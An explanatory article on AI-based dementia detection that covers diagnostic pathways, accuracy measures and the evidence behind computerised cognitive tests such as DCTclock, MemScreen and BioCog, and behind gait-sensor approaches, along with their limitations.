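# AI-based dementia detection: tests using cognition, movement, speech and brain scans, and why they are not yet routine

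## How dementia is diagnosed and what an AI test is meant to add

AI-based dementia detection uses machine-learning software to assess whether a person has a cognitive impairment, and sometimes its cause, from their task performance, movement, speech or brain scans. The software turns a recording into a score, which a clinician considers alongside everything else known about the patient. Developers present these tests as more accurate and objective than pencil-and-paper tests, and cheaper than an hour with a specialist.

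About 57 million people worldwide were living with dementia in 2021, with nearly 10 million new cases a year, according to *From cognitive screening to digital phenotyping* (Altuna, 2026). The same paper puts the global cost of dementia at US$1.31 trillion in 2019.

### A syndrome and a disease

Dementia is a loss of thinking abilities severe enough to interfere with daily life. It is a syndrome, meaning a set of problems that can have several causes. Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause and may account for 60–70% of cases. Others include damage to the brain's blood vessels (vascular dementia) and Lewy body disease, in which clumps of protein form inside nerve cells. Many older people have more than one of these conditions.

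Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is a measurable cognitive decline that leaves daily independence largely intact. Some, but not all, people with MCI later develop dementia. Clinicians distinguish the two conditions by daily function, which they assess by asking the person and a relative about tasks such as managing money, taking medicines and shopping. Two people with the same memory score can therefore receive different diagnoses, one of MCI and the other of dementia. A memory test can support a diagnosis of dementia but cannot establish it alone, whether a nurse or a computer scores it.

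Dementia is a syndrome, whereas Alzheimer's disease is a process in the brain marked by deposits of two proteins, amyloid and tau. These changes begin decades before any symptoms (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025, *Integration of AI diagnostic tools into clinical practice for Alzheimer's disease*). A person can therefore have Alzheimer's proteins in the brain without having dementia, and dementia can also have other causes.

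Specialists also disagree about when Alzheimer's disease begins. Suppose a woman of seventy lives independently and does well on every memory test, but a scan shows amyloid in her brain. She has Alzheimer's disease under the Alzheimer's Association's revised 2024 criteria, which define the disease by its biology. The International Working Group, a rival panel of researchers, wants symptoms as well as biology and cautions against giving her the diagnosis. If a speech test classes her as normal, it has missed a case under the Association's definition but is correct under the Working Group's. Altuna therefore warns that MCI, dementia, amyloid in the brain and eligibility for treatment are not equivalent targets, and that an accuracy figure is hard to interpret until the developer has named one of them.

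### From first complaint to diagnosis

Diagnosis usually begins when someone, often a relative, worries about a person's memory. A general practitioner (GP) asks about mood, sleep and medicines, takes blood to look for other explanations, and gives a brief cognitive test. Two of the best known are the Mini-Mental State Examination and the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, which include tasks such as remembering a few words, giving the date and copying a drawing. These tests cost almost nothing, but a highly educated person can decline a good deal and still score near the top, while someone who had little schooling may score low without having declined.

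If the concern remains, the GP refers the person to a memory clinic. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Survey of Memory Assessment Services in England, Wales and Jersey 2025* (2026) gives a fair picture of what happens there, based on 151 responses from these services. Staff take a history, ask about alcohol, falls, hearing and eyesight, and test thinking at more length. If they find delirium, a sudden confusion that is often temporary, most services send the patient back to the GP, to be referred again later. Many patients have a structural brain scan (MRI or CT), which can reveal reversible causes and help identify the type of dementia, though not everyone needs one. Of the services, 23% request this scan for everybody before the first assessment, 31% request it at the first assessment, and 44% decide case by case. Nearly all can refer patients for PET, a scan that uses a radioactive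 tracer to show brain activity or protein deposits. A clinician then weighs all this and decides whether the person has some type of dementia, MCI or neither.

The path looks similar in the United States, where patients see a primary care doctor first and a specialist later. *Review of Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Use in Alzheimer's Disease* (Breithaupt, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most primary care doctors say they lack the time and confidence for this work and prefer to refer patients. More than half of dementia diagnoses in primary care come only at a moderate or advanced stage. The review also cites a projection that the average wait for a dementia specialist will pass 40 months by 2027.

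British waits are shorter but uneven. Across the services that supplied figures, the Royal College of Psychiatrists found a median of 137 days from referral to diagnosis, up from 132 in its previous audit, with a range from 12 to 1,044 days. The median wait for a first appointment was 57 days, and the median from then to diagnosis was 69. These do not add up to 137 because medians generally can't be summed and some services supplied only one of the two figures. The National Audit of Dementia's *Spotlight Audit in Memory Assessment Services 2023* (2024) reported 151 days, but that was a mean, which a few very long waits pull upwards, so the lower figure of 137 does not show that waits have shortened.

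Official targets for how quickly dementia is diagnosed have become less strict. National guidance from 2018 proposed a diagnosis within six weeks for most patients. London's memory services have since moved to an 18-week standard, according to NHS England's *Evaluation of an 18 week Referral to treatment pathway in London* (2026). *Build an NHS Fit for the Future*, from the UK's public research funder, UKRI, sets a goal of 92% of referred patients getting their results within 18 weeks by 2029. The current share is around 60%, according to *£80m challenge for faster, better dementia diagnosis launched*, a government press release from October 2026 reposted by WebWire.

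Many people with dementia are not diagnosed at all. In England, 66.2% of those aged 65 or over who are thought to have dementia had a recorded diagnosis on 30 June 2026, according to NHS England's *Primary Care Dementia Data, June 2026* (2026). The health service aims for two thirds, and Good News For The UK's *NHS meets dementia diagnosis target for the first time since 2020* (2026) reported in November that it had met that goal. About a third are still undiagnosed, and Dementia Researcher's *BRAINIAC* (2026) puts the number of people with dementia in the UK as a whole at roughly 982,000. Most rich countries diagnose a smaller share, typically 20–50%, according to Healthwatch Greenwich's *Dementia diagnoses in England at a record high* (2024). The number of people who should have a diagnosis is an estimate, and the rate counts every recorded diagnosis, right or wrong, so it doesn't measure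 how often doctors were correct.

People in the UK wait an average of 3.5 years between first symptoms and diagnosis, according to the Alzheimer's Society, a charity whose finding is reported by Symonds (2026) in *Dementia care system failing patients in Wales, says charity*. Almost six months of that wait comes after the GP's referral, so roughly six sevenths of it comes before. BRAINIAC, a £20 million research hub that will build AI for ten new NHS clinics from 2029, aims to make assessment and diagnosis 30 to 50 per cent faster. If it halved the wait after referral, the average patient would be diagnosed about three months sooner, out of a total wait of 42 months. A test that brought people to the GP sooner, or helped the GP to refer sooner, could shorten the wait by much more, but it would have to work on a much less selected group of people, which is harder.

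### Four jobs for a test

A paper test yields a total score, while a tablet can also record how long the person hesitated before each answer, whether performance improved with practice, and how much it varied from day to day. The tablet also gives the instructions the same way every time. Altuna considers these real gains for sorting and following patients, but holds that no digital tool should assign a cause to a patient's symptoms by itself. Whether the gains matter depends on what the test is used for, and developers offer AI tests for at least four uses.

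Screening means testing people who have not reported symptoms. Most of them do not have the disease, so even a low false-positive rate produces many false positives, and the share of positive results that are correct (the positive predictive value) can be low. The company RetiSpec is developing a screening system that looks for signs of amyloid in images of the retina. The system is still in clinical validation.

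In triage, or sorting referrals, a test helps to decide which people who already have a complaint should go to the memory clinic, and how quickly. The serious mistake is to send home someone who needed to be seen. In 2026 UKRI chose nine technologies for testing in the NHS. One is a University of Exeter platform on which people track their own cognitive health, so that the clinic sees them at the right time. Another, Cognitron's 15-minute remote assessment, could plausibly serve the same purpose.

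A test that names the cause of dementia has to tell one type from another. Healthy volunteers are little use as a comparison group because the patient is already known to be unwell at this stage. StateViewer, a tool from the Mayo Clinic, matches a PET scan of the brain's sugar use to one of nine types of dementia. Naming the cause matters more than it used to because lecanemab and donanemab, antibody drugs that clear amyloid, are for people in the early symptomatic stages whose Alzheimer's disease a biological test has confirmed.

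Predicting decline is the hardest of the four to check, because the outcome isn't known until years later, and by then some participants have dropped out or died. A tool from the University of Cambridge, also among the nine, uses medical records, blood tests and cognitive tests to estimate how people at risk will progress.

Good results in one of these four jobs do not transfer well to the others. Separating people with obvious dementia from healthy volunteers is much easier than any of the four.

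### From a recording to a result

Most of these tests follow the same steps. A device records taps on a screen, a voice, a walk across a room or a scan, and software then analyses the recording in one of two ways. The first is to extract features, which are measurements that a person has chosen in advance, such as the length of pauses, the time between steps, or the volume of the hippocampus, a structure that supports memory and shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. NeuroQuant, a commercial program, measures brain structures on MRI in this way. The second is to feed the raw recording to a neural network, a model with many adjustable numbers, which finds patterns without being given features. PENSIEVE-AI uses a network to look for MCI and dementia in drawings made on a tablet. Clinicians can check a feature against their experience. A network may detect a pattern that nobody had thought to measure,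 but that pattern can come from the scanner or microphone rather than the patient.

Either way, the output is a score, say from 0 to 1. Somebody has to choose the threshold for acting on it, such as referring everyone who scores above 0.6. Software cannot settle that choice, because it is partly a value judgement about whether it is worse to miss a case of dementia or to refer someone who doesn't have it.

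The model gets its numbers from a training set, a group of people whose diagnoses the developers already know. The computer adjusts the model until its scores match those diagnoses as closely as possible. A flexible model can fit its training set almost perfectly by memorising individual quirks, so its accuracy on that group is a poor guide to its accuracy on new people. Developers therefore report accuracy on a test set, a separate group whose data they did not use to fit the model or choose the threshold.

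People in the test set usually come from the same study as people in the training set, so they were recruited the same way, scanned on the same machines and often seen by the same doctors. External validation partly addresses this limitation by testing the finished model, unaltered, on people from a different place, study or time.

### Measuring accuracy

Researchers judge a dementia test by comparing its results with a diagnosis called the reference standard. The most common standard is a specialist's diagnosis after a full assessment. For Alzheimer's disease in particular, researchers may use an amyloid PET scan or a sample of spinal fluid. An autopsy shows the disease most directly, but it can only be done after death, which may be years after the person took the test. For tests that predict dementia, the standard is what later happened to the person.

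None of these is perfect. When a study uses the specialist's diagnosis as the standard, any disagreement counts as an error by the test, even if the specialist was mistaken. Such a study can show that software agrees with specialists, but not that it is more accurate than they are. Specialists also differ in where they set the boundaries between diagnoses. The Royal College of Psychiatrists found that MCI made up anywhere from 0 to 63% of a service's combined MCI and dementia diagnoses. Poor coding and real differences between patients explain some of that spread (only 94 services supplied usable figures), but probably not all of it. A model trained on one clinic's diagnoses will learn to diagnose the way that clinic does.

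As an invented example, suppose researchers give a test to 200 people, half of whom have dementia according to the reference standard.

| | Dementia | No dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 85 | 20 |
| Test negative | 15 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, so a test that flags 85 out of 100 has a sensitivity of 85%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears, so a test that clears 80 out of 100 has a specificity of 80%. Both depend on the threshold for flagging someone. With a lower threshold, the same model might catch 95 out of 100 people with dementia (95% sensitivity) but wrongly flag 45 out of 100 people without it (55% specificity). A sensitivity quoted without its specificity is nearly useless, because a test that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100%.

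Researchers use the AUC, or "area under the curve", to compare models without fixing a threshold. Pairing each of the 100 people with dementia with each of the 100 without gives 10,000 pairs. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the person with dementia has the higher score, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 0.9 means the model puts 9,000 of the 10,000 pairs in the right order, and 1 is perfect. The AUC is useful for ranking models, but a clinic needs a threshold, and two models with the same AUC can perform quite differently at that threshold. The AUC also depends on who is in the two groups. The same model would probably do worse if the 100 unaffected people were replaced with patients who have depression and poor sleep.

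No AI test has a standard role in diagnosing dementia, and Breithaupt and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that AI had yet to enter routine dementia care. Here, a test is in routine practice when many ordinary clinics use it as a standard step of dementia assessment, with guidelines and funding behind it. Good accuracy, even under external validation, is not enough to achieve this. Regulators have cleared some products for sale, including NeuroQuant, and some clinics use their own tools. For example, primary care clinics affiliated with the University of California, San Francisco use a tablet test developed at the university.

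## Cognitive tests given and scored by computer

Computerised cognitive tests are the AI tests closest to what a GP already does. The patient does similar tasks on a phone or tablet, and software scores the results.

### Three designs

Some developers simply move a paper test to a screen. MOCA-CC, for example, is a Chinese computer version of the Montreal Cognitive Assessment that keeps the original tasks and adds up the points automatically. This makes scoring faster and more consistent, but Altuna points out that a digital version of a biased task may keep the same educational, cultural and sensory biases.

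Other developers invent tasks that would be hard to give on paper. In the Virtual Super Market, the person moves around a simulated shop with a shopping list. Cognigram, from the company Cogstate, uses card tasks to measure reaction speed, attention and memory. Doctors don't know what a normal score on a new task is, so developers first have to collect results from many people of different ages. *Remote digital cognitive assessment for aging and dementia* reports such results from 1,109 British adults aged 45 to 85 who completed OCTAL, a set of online tasks from Oxford.

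The third design also records how the person reaches an answer, including the delay before it, any corrections and the path of the pen. Two people may draw equally good clocks, one in half a minute and the other after several long hesitations, and most paper scoring systems would give them the same mark. A product can combine designs. The tablet test from northern China described below, for example, puts a paper test on a screen and also records pen strokes.

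Most of the published evidence comes from small studies. Cornacchia, Bonvino and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Screening for Early Identification of Cognitive Impairment*, reviewed 30 studies with 3,840 participants in all, an average of 128 each. One study of a set of memory games, Panoramix, reported 100% sensitivity and 100% specificity, but it had 11 participants, of whom three had mild cognitive impairment (MCI). The review included only studies that compared people with MCI to healthy volunteers, not to the mix of patients a GP sees.

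### The digital clock, step by step

Clinicians have used the clock-drawing test for more than 50 years. They ask the person to draw a clock face with all the numbers and set the hands to ten past eleven, then to copy a pre-drawn clock. Souillard-Mandar, Penney and colleagues automated this test and describe their version in *DCTclock* (2021). The company Linus Health now owns that version.

First, the device records the drawing. In the original version, the person uses a pen that feels like an ordinary ballpoint. According to *Digital Clock Drawing as an Alzheimer's Disease Susceptibility Biomarker*, a camera in the pen reads a faint pattern of dots on the paper and records the pen's two coordinates and the time every 12 milliseconds. The current version uses an iPad and stylus. It needs a quiet room, and a stable internet connection to send the data to the company's servers for analysis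 (*Digital clock assessment in South Asian setting*).

The software then has to identify each stroke, because it can't measure the pause before the hour hand without first finding the hour hand. In an earlier research version, two people labelled every stroke and a third settled their disagreements. DCTclock instead uses a convolutional neural network, a type of model often used to recognise images. The developers trained it on labelled clock drawings and a public collection of handwritten digits. A set of rules groups neighbouring strokes in different ways, and the network estimates how likely each group is to be a particular digit, a hand or part of the clock face.

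When drawing a clock from memory, the typical (median) impaired person took 44 seconds, compared with 34 for an unimpaired person. Their longest pause was 6.9 seconds rather than 4.5, and they moved the pen around the clock face about a third more slowly. "Percent think time", the share of the total time that the pen spends off the paper, hardly differed, at 62% for impaired people and 59% for the others, presumably because impaired people draw slowly as well as pausing for longer. Some of that time may not be spent thinking, since a person with stiff fingers may also lift the pen for a while.

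Finally, the software turns the measurements into a score using logistic regression. This method multiplies each measurement by a weight learned from the training set, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The version used here, Lasso, sets the weights of unhelpful measurements to zero. DCTclock calculates four scores for each of the two clocks, covering drawing efficiency, information processing, movement and spatial reasoning. A second regression combines these eight scores into one number from 0 to 100. A score below 60 counts as impaired, and one from 60 to 74 as indeterminate. The developers dropped measurements that clinicians found opaque, even though this slightly reduced accuracy.

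The researchers built the model on half of a group of 1,833 people and tested it on the other half. Among the 591 people in the test half who had also taken the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), the AUC was 0.89 for the clock test and 0.85 for the MMSE. At 90% specificity, the clock test detected 74% of impaired people and the MMSE 67%. This is a modest lead, and the comparison was easy for both tests because of how the groups were chosen. The impaired people were patients at a hospital neurology service, while the unimpaired people were volunteers in the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running community study. The team had excluded 581 Framingham members because an examiner suspected a cognitive problem, but these are the doubtful cases that GPs need help with.

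A later study, *Digital Clock and Recall is superior to the Mini-Mental State Examination* (Jannati, Toro-Serey and colleagues, 2024), tested a version of the clock test that adds three words to remember. Its 706 participants all came from one research project, and most of the impaired ones had only mild problems. The AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.63 for the MMSE. Since the MMSE's AUC fell even further than the clock test's, the drop probably has more to do with the participants and the reference standard than with the test. The standard was quite loose. It counted people as impaired if they scored at least one standard deviation below average for their age on a memory or planning test, as roughly 16% of the general population would on any one test. A stricter limit for memory gave a similar gap between the two tests.

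The digital test took 2.5 minutes, against six for the MMSE, and caught more impaired people (67% against 57%), but it also wrongly flagged more unimpaired people (39% against 31%). Jannati and colleagues, most of whom worked for Linus Health, stress that the digital test flagged 84 of 104 people with poor word memory who had passed the MMSE. But all 104 had the impairment, so this result cannot show how many healthy people the same cut-off would flag. *Performance of Older Adults on the Digital Clock and Recall Test* compared the test with the Montreal Cognitive Assessment in 114 primary care patients. The digital test had already flagged all of them, so the study cannot show how many cases the test missed.

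### Three larger studies and the paper tests

*MemScreen* (Dumurgier, Paquet and colleagues, 2025) tested a free phone app that GPs and nurses could use to look for MCI. The patient learns 12 words, answers short questions (today's date, sums, reading a clock) and then picks out the 12 words from a longer list. The test takes about five minutes.

The first group was 2,118 people from Whitehall II, a study of former British civil servants, with an average age of 76. The researchers had no clinical diagnoses of MCI, so they counted people as impaired if their combined score on three other tests was at least one standard deviation below the group's average. By this measure, 308 people were impaired. MemScreen's AUC was 0.86 and the MMSE's was 0.79. At their best cut-offs, both tests identified about 79% of the impaired people, but MemScreen correctly classified 79% of the others as unimpaired,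 compared with 65% for the MMSE.

The second group was 303 patients without a dementia diagnosis at five French memory clinics, of whom 142 did poorly on a detailed test of word memory. MemScreen's AUC was 0.87, similar to its AUC in the first group, and the MMSE's was 0.72. But when the researchers applied the cut-off from Whitehall II to the clinic patients, sensitivity rose to 93% and specificity fell to 54%. The app would have flagged about 74 of the 161 patients whose word memory was fine, though some of them may have had other cognitive problems.

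The published formula helps to explain this. MemScreen uses only the number of points (out of 34) and the time taken:

z = 1.605 + 0.017 × seconds − 0.267 × points

Logistic regression converts z into a probability, and the app's cut-off is 0.13. Losing a point counts about as much as taking 16 seconds longer. Someone who answers everything correctly still crosses the cut-off if they take more than about 328 seconds. The median time was 258 seconds in Whitehall II but 335 in the clinics, so at least half of the clinic patients would have crossed it even with perfect answers. Some people are slow because of a brain disease, and others because they have never used a smartphone or can't read the print.

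The study from northern China involved people with much less schooling, nearly half of whom had six years of education or less. *Effectiveness of digital screening tools in detecting cognitive impairment among community-dwelling elderly* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covered 1,083 people aged 65 or over from six communities in Shanxi province, five of them rural. The researchers put the Mini-Cog, a very short paper test, on a tablet. The person hears three words, draws a clock with a stylus and recalls the words, and the software takes 27 measurements of the drawing. Clinical assessment found that 337 participants had MCI or dementia.

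The tablet test's AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.84 for both the MMSE and the AD8, a questionnaire with eight questions about changes in memory and daily life. At the cut-offs used, the AD8 did slightly better than the tablet test, correctly classifying 72% of impaired people and 88% of the others, compared with 69% and 85%. The researchers had used the AD8, the MMSE and the Mini-Cog to make the diagnoses, which gave all three tests an advantage, including the tablet version of the Mini-Cog. The test set was also a random 30% of the same participants, with no external validation. On this evidence, recording the pen strokes would give a GP little more information than the AD8. The tablet test was nearly useless for separating MCI from dementia (AUC 0.56), a distinction that depends on daily function.

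The strongest of the three studies is the Swedish paper *Primary care detection of Alzheimer's disease using a self-administered digital cognitive test* (Tideman, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built BioCog, an 11-minute tablet test with a ten-word memory list, a task measuring mental speed and questions about the date. They fitted the model to 223 memory clinic patients, then tested it without changing it on 403 patients from 19 primary care centres. The reference standard was a 30-minute set of tests given by neuropsychologists, on which a score 1.5 standard deviations below the norm counted as impaired.

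BioCog's AUC was 0.96 in the memory clinic and 0.93 in primary care, a small drop considering that the primary care patients were older and less educated and had more heart disease. It correctly classified 85% of the primary care patients, with a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 82%. The patients' own doctors correctly classified 73%, even though they had a paper test score, a brain scan and the patient's history. Among the 381 people who took every test, BioCog correctly classified 84%, the Mini-Cog 75%, the MMSE 71% and the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) 67%. The MoCA identified 98% of impaired people but correctly ruled out impairment in only 27% of the rest.

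This lead may be slightly overstated. The paper tests used published cut-offs, whereas BioCog's came from patients in the same part of Sweden, though BioCog still did better when the team compared the full range of scores. The reference standard was also a set of cognitive tests, which resembles BioCog more than it resembles a doctor's overall judgement. When the team instead used a rating that includes daily function, BioCog's accuracy fell only to 82%. BioCog needed two cut-offs to reach 90% accuracy, and the 18% of patients who scored between them got no result.

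BioCog's figures apply to a selected group. Doctors had excluded people whose complaints clearly came from depression or poor sleep, and 57% of the rest were impaired. The team did not test BioCog for screening the general population or in languages other than Swedish, and did not study whether it helps doctors make better decisions. The team also tried following BioCog with a blood test for Alzheimer's disease, but that is separate from how well the tablet detects impairment.

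### A risk filter for people at home

PREDICTOM, a European research project, starts earlier, with people aged 50 or over who have no diagnosis of MCI or dementia. Participants need at least one reason for concern, such as a parent with dementia, high blood pressure or a feeling that their memory is getting worse. *Screening for Alzheimer's disease in the community using an AI-driven screening platform* (Brem, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for 4,000 people to do tests at home and for 615 of them, chosen with the help of an AI filter, to go on to a clinic. The clinic visits include an MRI scan and either an amyloid PET scan or a spinal fluid test, which would be too expensive to give everyone.

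Botz, Brem and colleagues (2025), in *Risk stratification for the enrichment of potential high-risk groups*, describe a two-part method for finding people potentially at high risk of dementia. First, a machine-learning model built on UK Biobank, a large British health study, uses common risk factors to estimate a person's risk of developing dementia within three to five years. The second part uses data from an online study called PROTECT to compare the person's cognitive test results with those expected at their age, since the same memory score might be normal at 75 but worrying at 55. A ranking method then combines the two results, and the project invites people from the top and bottom of the list.

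In October 2026, Predictom's *AI-Powered Screening Tool Helps Identify People at Higher Risk of Dementia* reported that, in the group used to develop the models, adding the cognitive model identified 28% more people as at elevated risk than risk factors alone. This doesn't show greater accuracy, because adding a second criterion usually flags more people, rightly or wrongly. By May 2026, 1,180 participants had finished the home stage, and the filter had put 189 in the higher-risk group and 202 in the lower-risk group. Nobody has yet checked these groups against blood or spinal fluid markers of Alzheimer's disease.

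That check is planned, but if only people from the two groups go to the clinic, the filter will look more accurate than it would among everyone who did the home tests. The other 789 people, two thirds of the total, fell between the groups, where most of the hard cases are.

### How much of this is AI

All of these products score answers automatically, which computers could do decades ago. They differ in which part a computer has fitted to data.

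| Test | Ordinary automated scoring | Fitted to data |
|---|---|---|
| MemScreen | Counts points and times the test | One formula with two inputs |
| BioCog | Counts words and correct responses, times word recall | Logistic regression with six inputs, including age |
| DCTclock | Measures pauses, speeds and lengths | Neural network that labels strokes, then two rounds of logistic regression |
| Shanxi tablet test | Counts recalled words, measures strokes | LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees |
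| PREDICTOM filter | Scores questionnaires and cognitive tests | Risk model and age-adjusted cognitive model |

MemScreen uses logistic regression, which most textbooks count as machine learning, but a nurse could work out the result with a calculator. DCTclock depends much more on AI, because without its neural network someone would have to label every pen stroke by hand.

Using more AI does not seem to make these tests more accurate. BioCog has one of the simplest models and the best evidence. One of its tasks alone, recalling ten words after a delay, had an AUC of 0.88 in primary care, compared with 0.93 for the full model. Much of its advantage over the Mini-Cog, which asks for three words, may therefore come from its longer memory test. It would be useful to try a ten-word paper test with the same patients. It might close much of the gap, though someone would have to take the time to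 give and score it.

### Where the tests break down

Accuracy figures cover only the people who finished the test. The Shanxi study left out people with cataracts and anyone whose sight or hearing stopped them completing the assessments, and PREDICTOM excludes people whose sensory or physical impairments would prevent them from taking part. Ordinary clinics have to assess these patients too. Of the 1,083 people in the Shanxi study, 193 did not complete the drawing. Jannati and colleagues left out the clocks that their software could not analyse, which were 4% of those in the original data. People who can't finish are probably more likely to be impaired, and if so, the published figures are somewhat too high.

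Education still affects scores when a test is given on a screen. Jannati and colleagues found that it affected their digital test about as much as the MMSE, although the difference between Hispanic and non-Hispanic participants was smaller on the digital test. MemScreen seems less affected than the MMSE. Taking age, sex and education into account raised the MMSE's AUC from 0.79 to 0.83, but MemScreen's only from 0.86 to 0.87. Whitehall II participants had all worked for the civil service, however, so this may not hold for people who had little schooling or never worked in an office.

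Familiarity with devices is a newer problem that paper tests mostly avoid. Cornacchia and colleagues cite figures showing that more than 61% of women aged 55 to 74 in the EU do not use internet banking. PREDICTOM requires a computer or touchscreen and internet access. Its British and Norwegian participants must already belong to an online research study, so they are probably more at ease with computers than most people their age.

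"Self-administered" tests usually still need someone else in the room. With MemScreen, a health worker starts the test and makes sure the patient completes each part. In *Feasibility of digital multidomain cognitive testing in mild cognitive impairment and dementia*, every primary care patient finished a set of tablet tests, but occupational therapists gave some help in most cases. *Adaptive pathways for multimodal community-based detection of cognitive impairment* used Cognigram with groups of four to six people, each supervised by at least two trained staff. Even with this supervision, the tests may well save a specialist's time.

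At home, no examiner is present to notice that the television is on or that a spouse is helping with the answers. People can also give up before finishing. PREDICTOM's home stage, including questionnaires and blood and saliva samples, takes well over two hours by the protocol's estimates. In an earlier conference abstract, *Prediction of Alzheimer's disease using an AI driven screening platform*, Brem, Khan and colleagues (2025) planned to count dropouts and requests for help among the first thousand or so participants, but gave no results.

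Repeated testing can also hide decline, because people get better at a test by taking it. Suppose a man recalls six words out of ten. A year later, his illness makes him forget one more word, but familiarity with the test helps him remember another, so he scores six again and appears stable. *Assessing verbal and spatial memory via smartphone*, a study of multiple sclerosis, notes that patients taking a placebo in drug trials improve on a standard cognitive test, and that researchers attribute this to practice.

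Changing the content helps, as when the Shanxi tablet picks one of six word lists at random. But people can still get used to the tablet or find a better way to memorise a list. A developer can also measure how much healthy people improve when they repeat the test on the same schedule, and compare each patient's change with theirs. Failing to improve might itself be a warning sign.

The main MemScreen, Shanxi and BioCog results come from testing people once, so they can't show whether any of these tests would detect decline in one person over several years. Frank, Ault and colleagues (2026), in *Cognigram Computerized Cognitive Testing*, studied this question for Cognigram by asking people with MCI to take it and conventional tests over four years, while a blinded panel of experts decided who had declined.

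## Walking, hand and eye movements, and monitoring at home

People get better at memory tests by repeating them, which can hide a decline. A clinician could time the same walk down a corridor every year without this problem, because most adults are already well practised at walking. Walking also requires no schooling. Researchers have therefore tried to detect cognitive impairment from how people walk, tap their fingers, move their eyes and find their way around, and from sensors in their homes.

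### Walking and thinking at once

Walking requires attention and planning. Someone in the early stages of cognitive decline can often compensate and walk quite normally, so a plain walking test may not detect the decline, according to *Advances in gait research related to Alzheimer's disease* (2025). Researchers therefore add a second task, such as counting backwards. The two tasks compete for attention, and a person with little to spare will slow down, step less regularly or lose track of the numbers.

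The dual-task cost is the share of their normal speed that people lose when they add the second task:

dual-task cost = (single-task speed − dual-task speed) / single-task speed

Suppose a woman normally walks at 1.2 metres per second, and at 0.9 while counting. Her dual-task cost, the proportion by which she slows, is (1.2 − 0.9) / 1.2 = 0.25, or 25%. A man who slows from 0.8 to 0.6 also slows by 25%, although he was much slower to begin with, so the speeds themselves still matter. The result also depends on which task people prioritise. If the woman keeps up her pace but stops counting, her dual-task cost is zero, and only a record of the counting would reveal the difficulty.

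The second task has to be hard enough to reveal impairment. Ghoraani, Boettcher and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease using dual-task gait assessments*, had people recite the alphabet on one walk and count backwards from 100 in threes on another. How much people slowed down while counting distinguished healthy people from impaired ones, but how much they slowed down while reciting the alphabet did not.

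Adding a suitable second task can substantially improve a walking test. In *Dual-task turn velocity* (2024), walking speed detected MCI with an AUC of 0.69 when people only walked and 0.79 when they also did a second task. *Multimodal Integration of Gait Dysfunction, Amyloid PET, and Plasma Biomarkers* (2026) also found dual-task walking better than plain walking, at identifying which people with MCI had amyloid in the brain. It is less clear that doctors would learn anything more about these patients from a walking test than they already do from the biological tests.

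### From a sensor to a score

Many of these studies use an inertial sensor, a small device worn on the lower back or ankle. It contains an accelerometer, which measures changes in speed in three directions, and a gyroscope, which measures rotation. Some sensors also have a magnetometer, which works like a compass. *Clinical assessment of gait and functional mobility* (2020) describes a single sensor on the lower back as practical for homes and clinics because it takes little time to set up.

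The software first has to find the steps. Each heel strike sends a jolt up the leg that appears as a peak in the acceleration signal. The time between one peak and the next is the step time. Researchers often discard the first and last few steps, when the person is speeding up or slowing down.

Next, the software turns the steps into features, such as speed, steps per minute, stride length, time spent with both feet on the ground, and step-to-step variability. For example, two people might both average 0.55 seconds per step, but one person's steps all last between 0.54 and 0.56 seconds while the other's range from 0.45 to 0.65. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, shows this difference. A classifier, the model that makes the final decision, then combines the features into a score.

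A pressure-sensitive mat or a camera can replace the body-worn sensor. Jin, Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Detection of gait impairment can enhance the early diagnosis*, filmed 263 people with three cameras. Their software located points on the body in the video and treated each low point in the foot's path as a step. This method requires a clear view of the person and enough room for them to walk.

### What the walking studies found

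Three studies from 2021 to 2024 show what this approach had achieved before the latest work. In the first, Ghoraani and colleagues had 78 people walk along a pressure mat about six metres long. Of these, 32 were healthy, 26 had MCI and 20 had Alzheimer's disease. The model used only their walking, not their answers to the second task. It separated healthy people from the other two groups with 86% accuracy, compared with 88% for a model that used only the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a paper test that takes 10 to 12 minutes. It told all three groups apart with 78% accuracy, compared with 83% for the model that used the paper test.

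Age may explain much of even this result. The healthy participants were 65 on average, those with MCI 77 and those with Alzheimer's disease 81. If ages in each group roughly follow a bell curve, age alone would have an AUC of about 0.87, meaning that a random impaired participant would be older than a random healthy one about 87% of the time. People slow down as they age whether or not their memory is failing, and the researchers did not adjust for this. They also seem to have chosen the most useful features using data from all 78 people, including those they later used for testing, which tends to inflate accuracy.

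The second study, by Jeon and colleagues, used accelerometers and gyroscopes during complex walking tasks to distinguish people with MCI from healthy people. *Artificial intelligence detection of cognitive impairment in older adults during walking* (Obuchi, Kojima and colleagues, 2024) gives its accuracy as 73–74%, citing a 2021 conference abstract. That figure means little without knowing what share of participants had MCI. If 70% did, a model that called everybody impaired would be right 70% of the time. The approach in *Early Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis Using Wearable Sensors and Multilevel Gait Assessment* (2023) would be hard to fit into a GP appointment, because it uses seven body-worn devices and seven kinds of walking test.

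The third study, Obuchi and colleagues' own, tested the people most like those who would take a screening test. The participants were 879 older people living in the community in Japan, none of whom had dementia. They walked a 16-metre path twice at a comfortable speed, with sensors on the pelvis and left ankle. For each stride, a small neural network received the average of each of 12 signals and the stride's duration. The reference standard was an MMSE score below 24, which 54 people had. The model reached a sensitivity of 96.1%, a specificity of 64.3% and an AUC of 0.833.

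These figures are for strides, not people. The researchers sensibly kept each person's strides in either the training set or the test set, but that left only 11 impaired people for testing. The model flagged 148 of their 154 strides. One person's strides are much alike, so the sample is closer to 11 observations than to 154. Even if the model had correctly identified all 11 people, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as about 72%. Specificity ranged from 35% to 89% across 30 test sets that differed only in which strides from unimpaired people they included. Half the strides in each test set came from impaired people, who made up 6% of the participants, so the published predictive values would not hold in the community.

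Measuring walking speed alone might have achieved much of the model's performance. The impaired people walked at 1.2 metres per second on average and the others at 1.4. Judging by the spread of speeds in each group, speed alone would have had an AUC of roughly 0.7. The model probably improves on that, but its inputs were averages, which discard most of the variation within and between strides. Obuchi and colleagues suggest adding measures of variability.

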